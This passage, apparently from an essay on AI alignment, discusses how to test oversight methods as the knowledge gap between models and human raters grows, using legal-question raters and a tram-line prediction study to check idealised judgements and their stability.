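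*The method must keep working as the capability gap between model and rater grows*, since it is meant for models that know more than today's. Researchers can vary the gap now by having lawyers, law students and people with no legal training judge the same model's answers to legal questions. Suppose the three groups accept 10%, 20% and 40% of wrong answers with one method, and 15%, 16% and 17% with another. The first is better for lawyers, but the second is a safer choice for a model that knows more law than any lawyer, because its error rate rises less as the gap grows. Even then, the trend might not continue beyond the range tested.

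For idealised raters, developers also need an approximation they can check. For example, a model might predict how residents would judge a proposed tram line after studying it for ten hours. Researchers could then pay 50 residents to do so, without showing them the prediction or exposing them to the model's arguments, and compare their judgements with the prediction. Nobody can run this check for a thousand years of reflection, but repeating it at one, ten and a hundred hours would show whether the predictions get worse as study time increases. A further complication, which Railton recognised, is that giving people the information they need to discover their interests may change those interests. Researchers could detect some of these changes, such as those due to the time and attention alone, by adding a comparison group that spends the same time studying something else.

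Finally, an idealised rater needs *stable verdicts*. To test this, half of the residents could read the case for the tram first, and the other half could read the case against it first. If 70% of the first group support the tram but only 45% of the second do, their considered judgement depends on the reading order, and a system trained to predict a single verdict would be choosing an order that nobody had approved. It would do better to report the disagreement, much as Yudkowsky's AI would pause when people's wishes were too unpredictable. Stability alone is weak evidence that a verdict is right, though, because residents can be consistently wrong.
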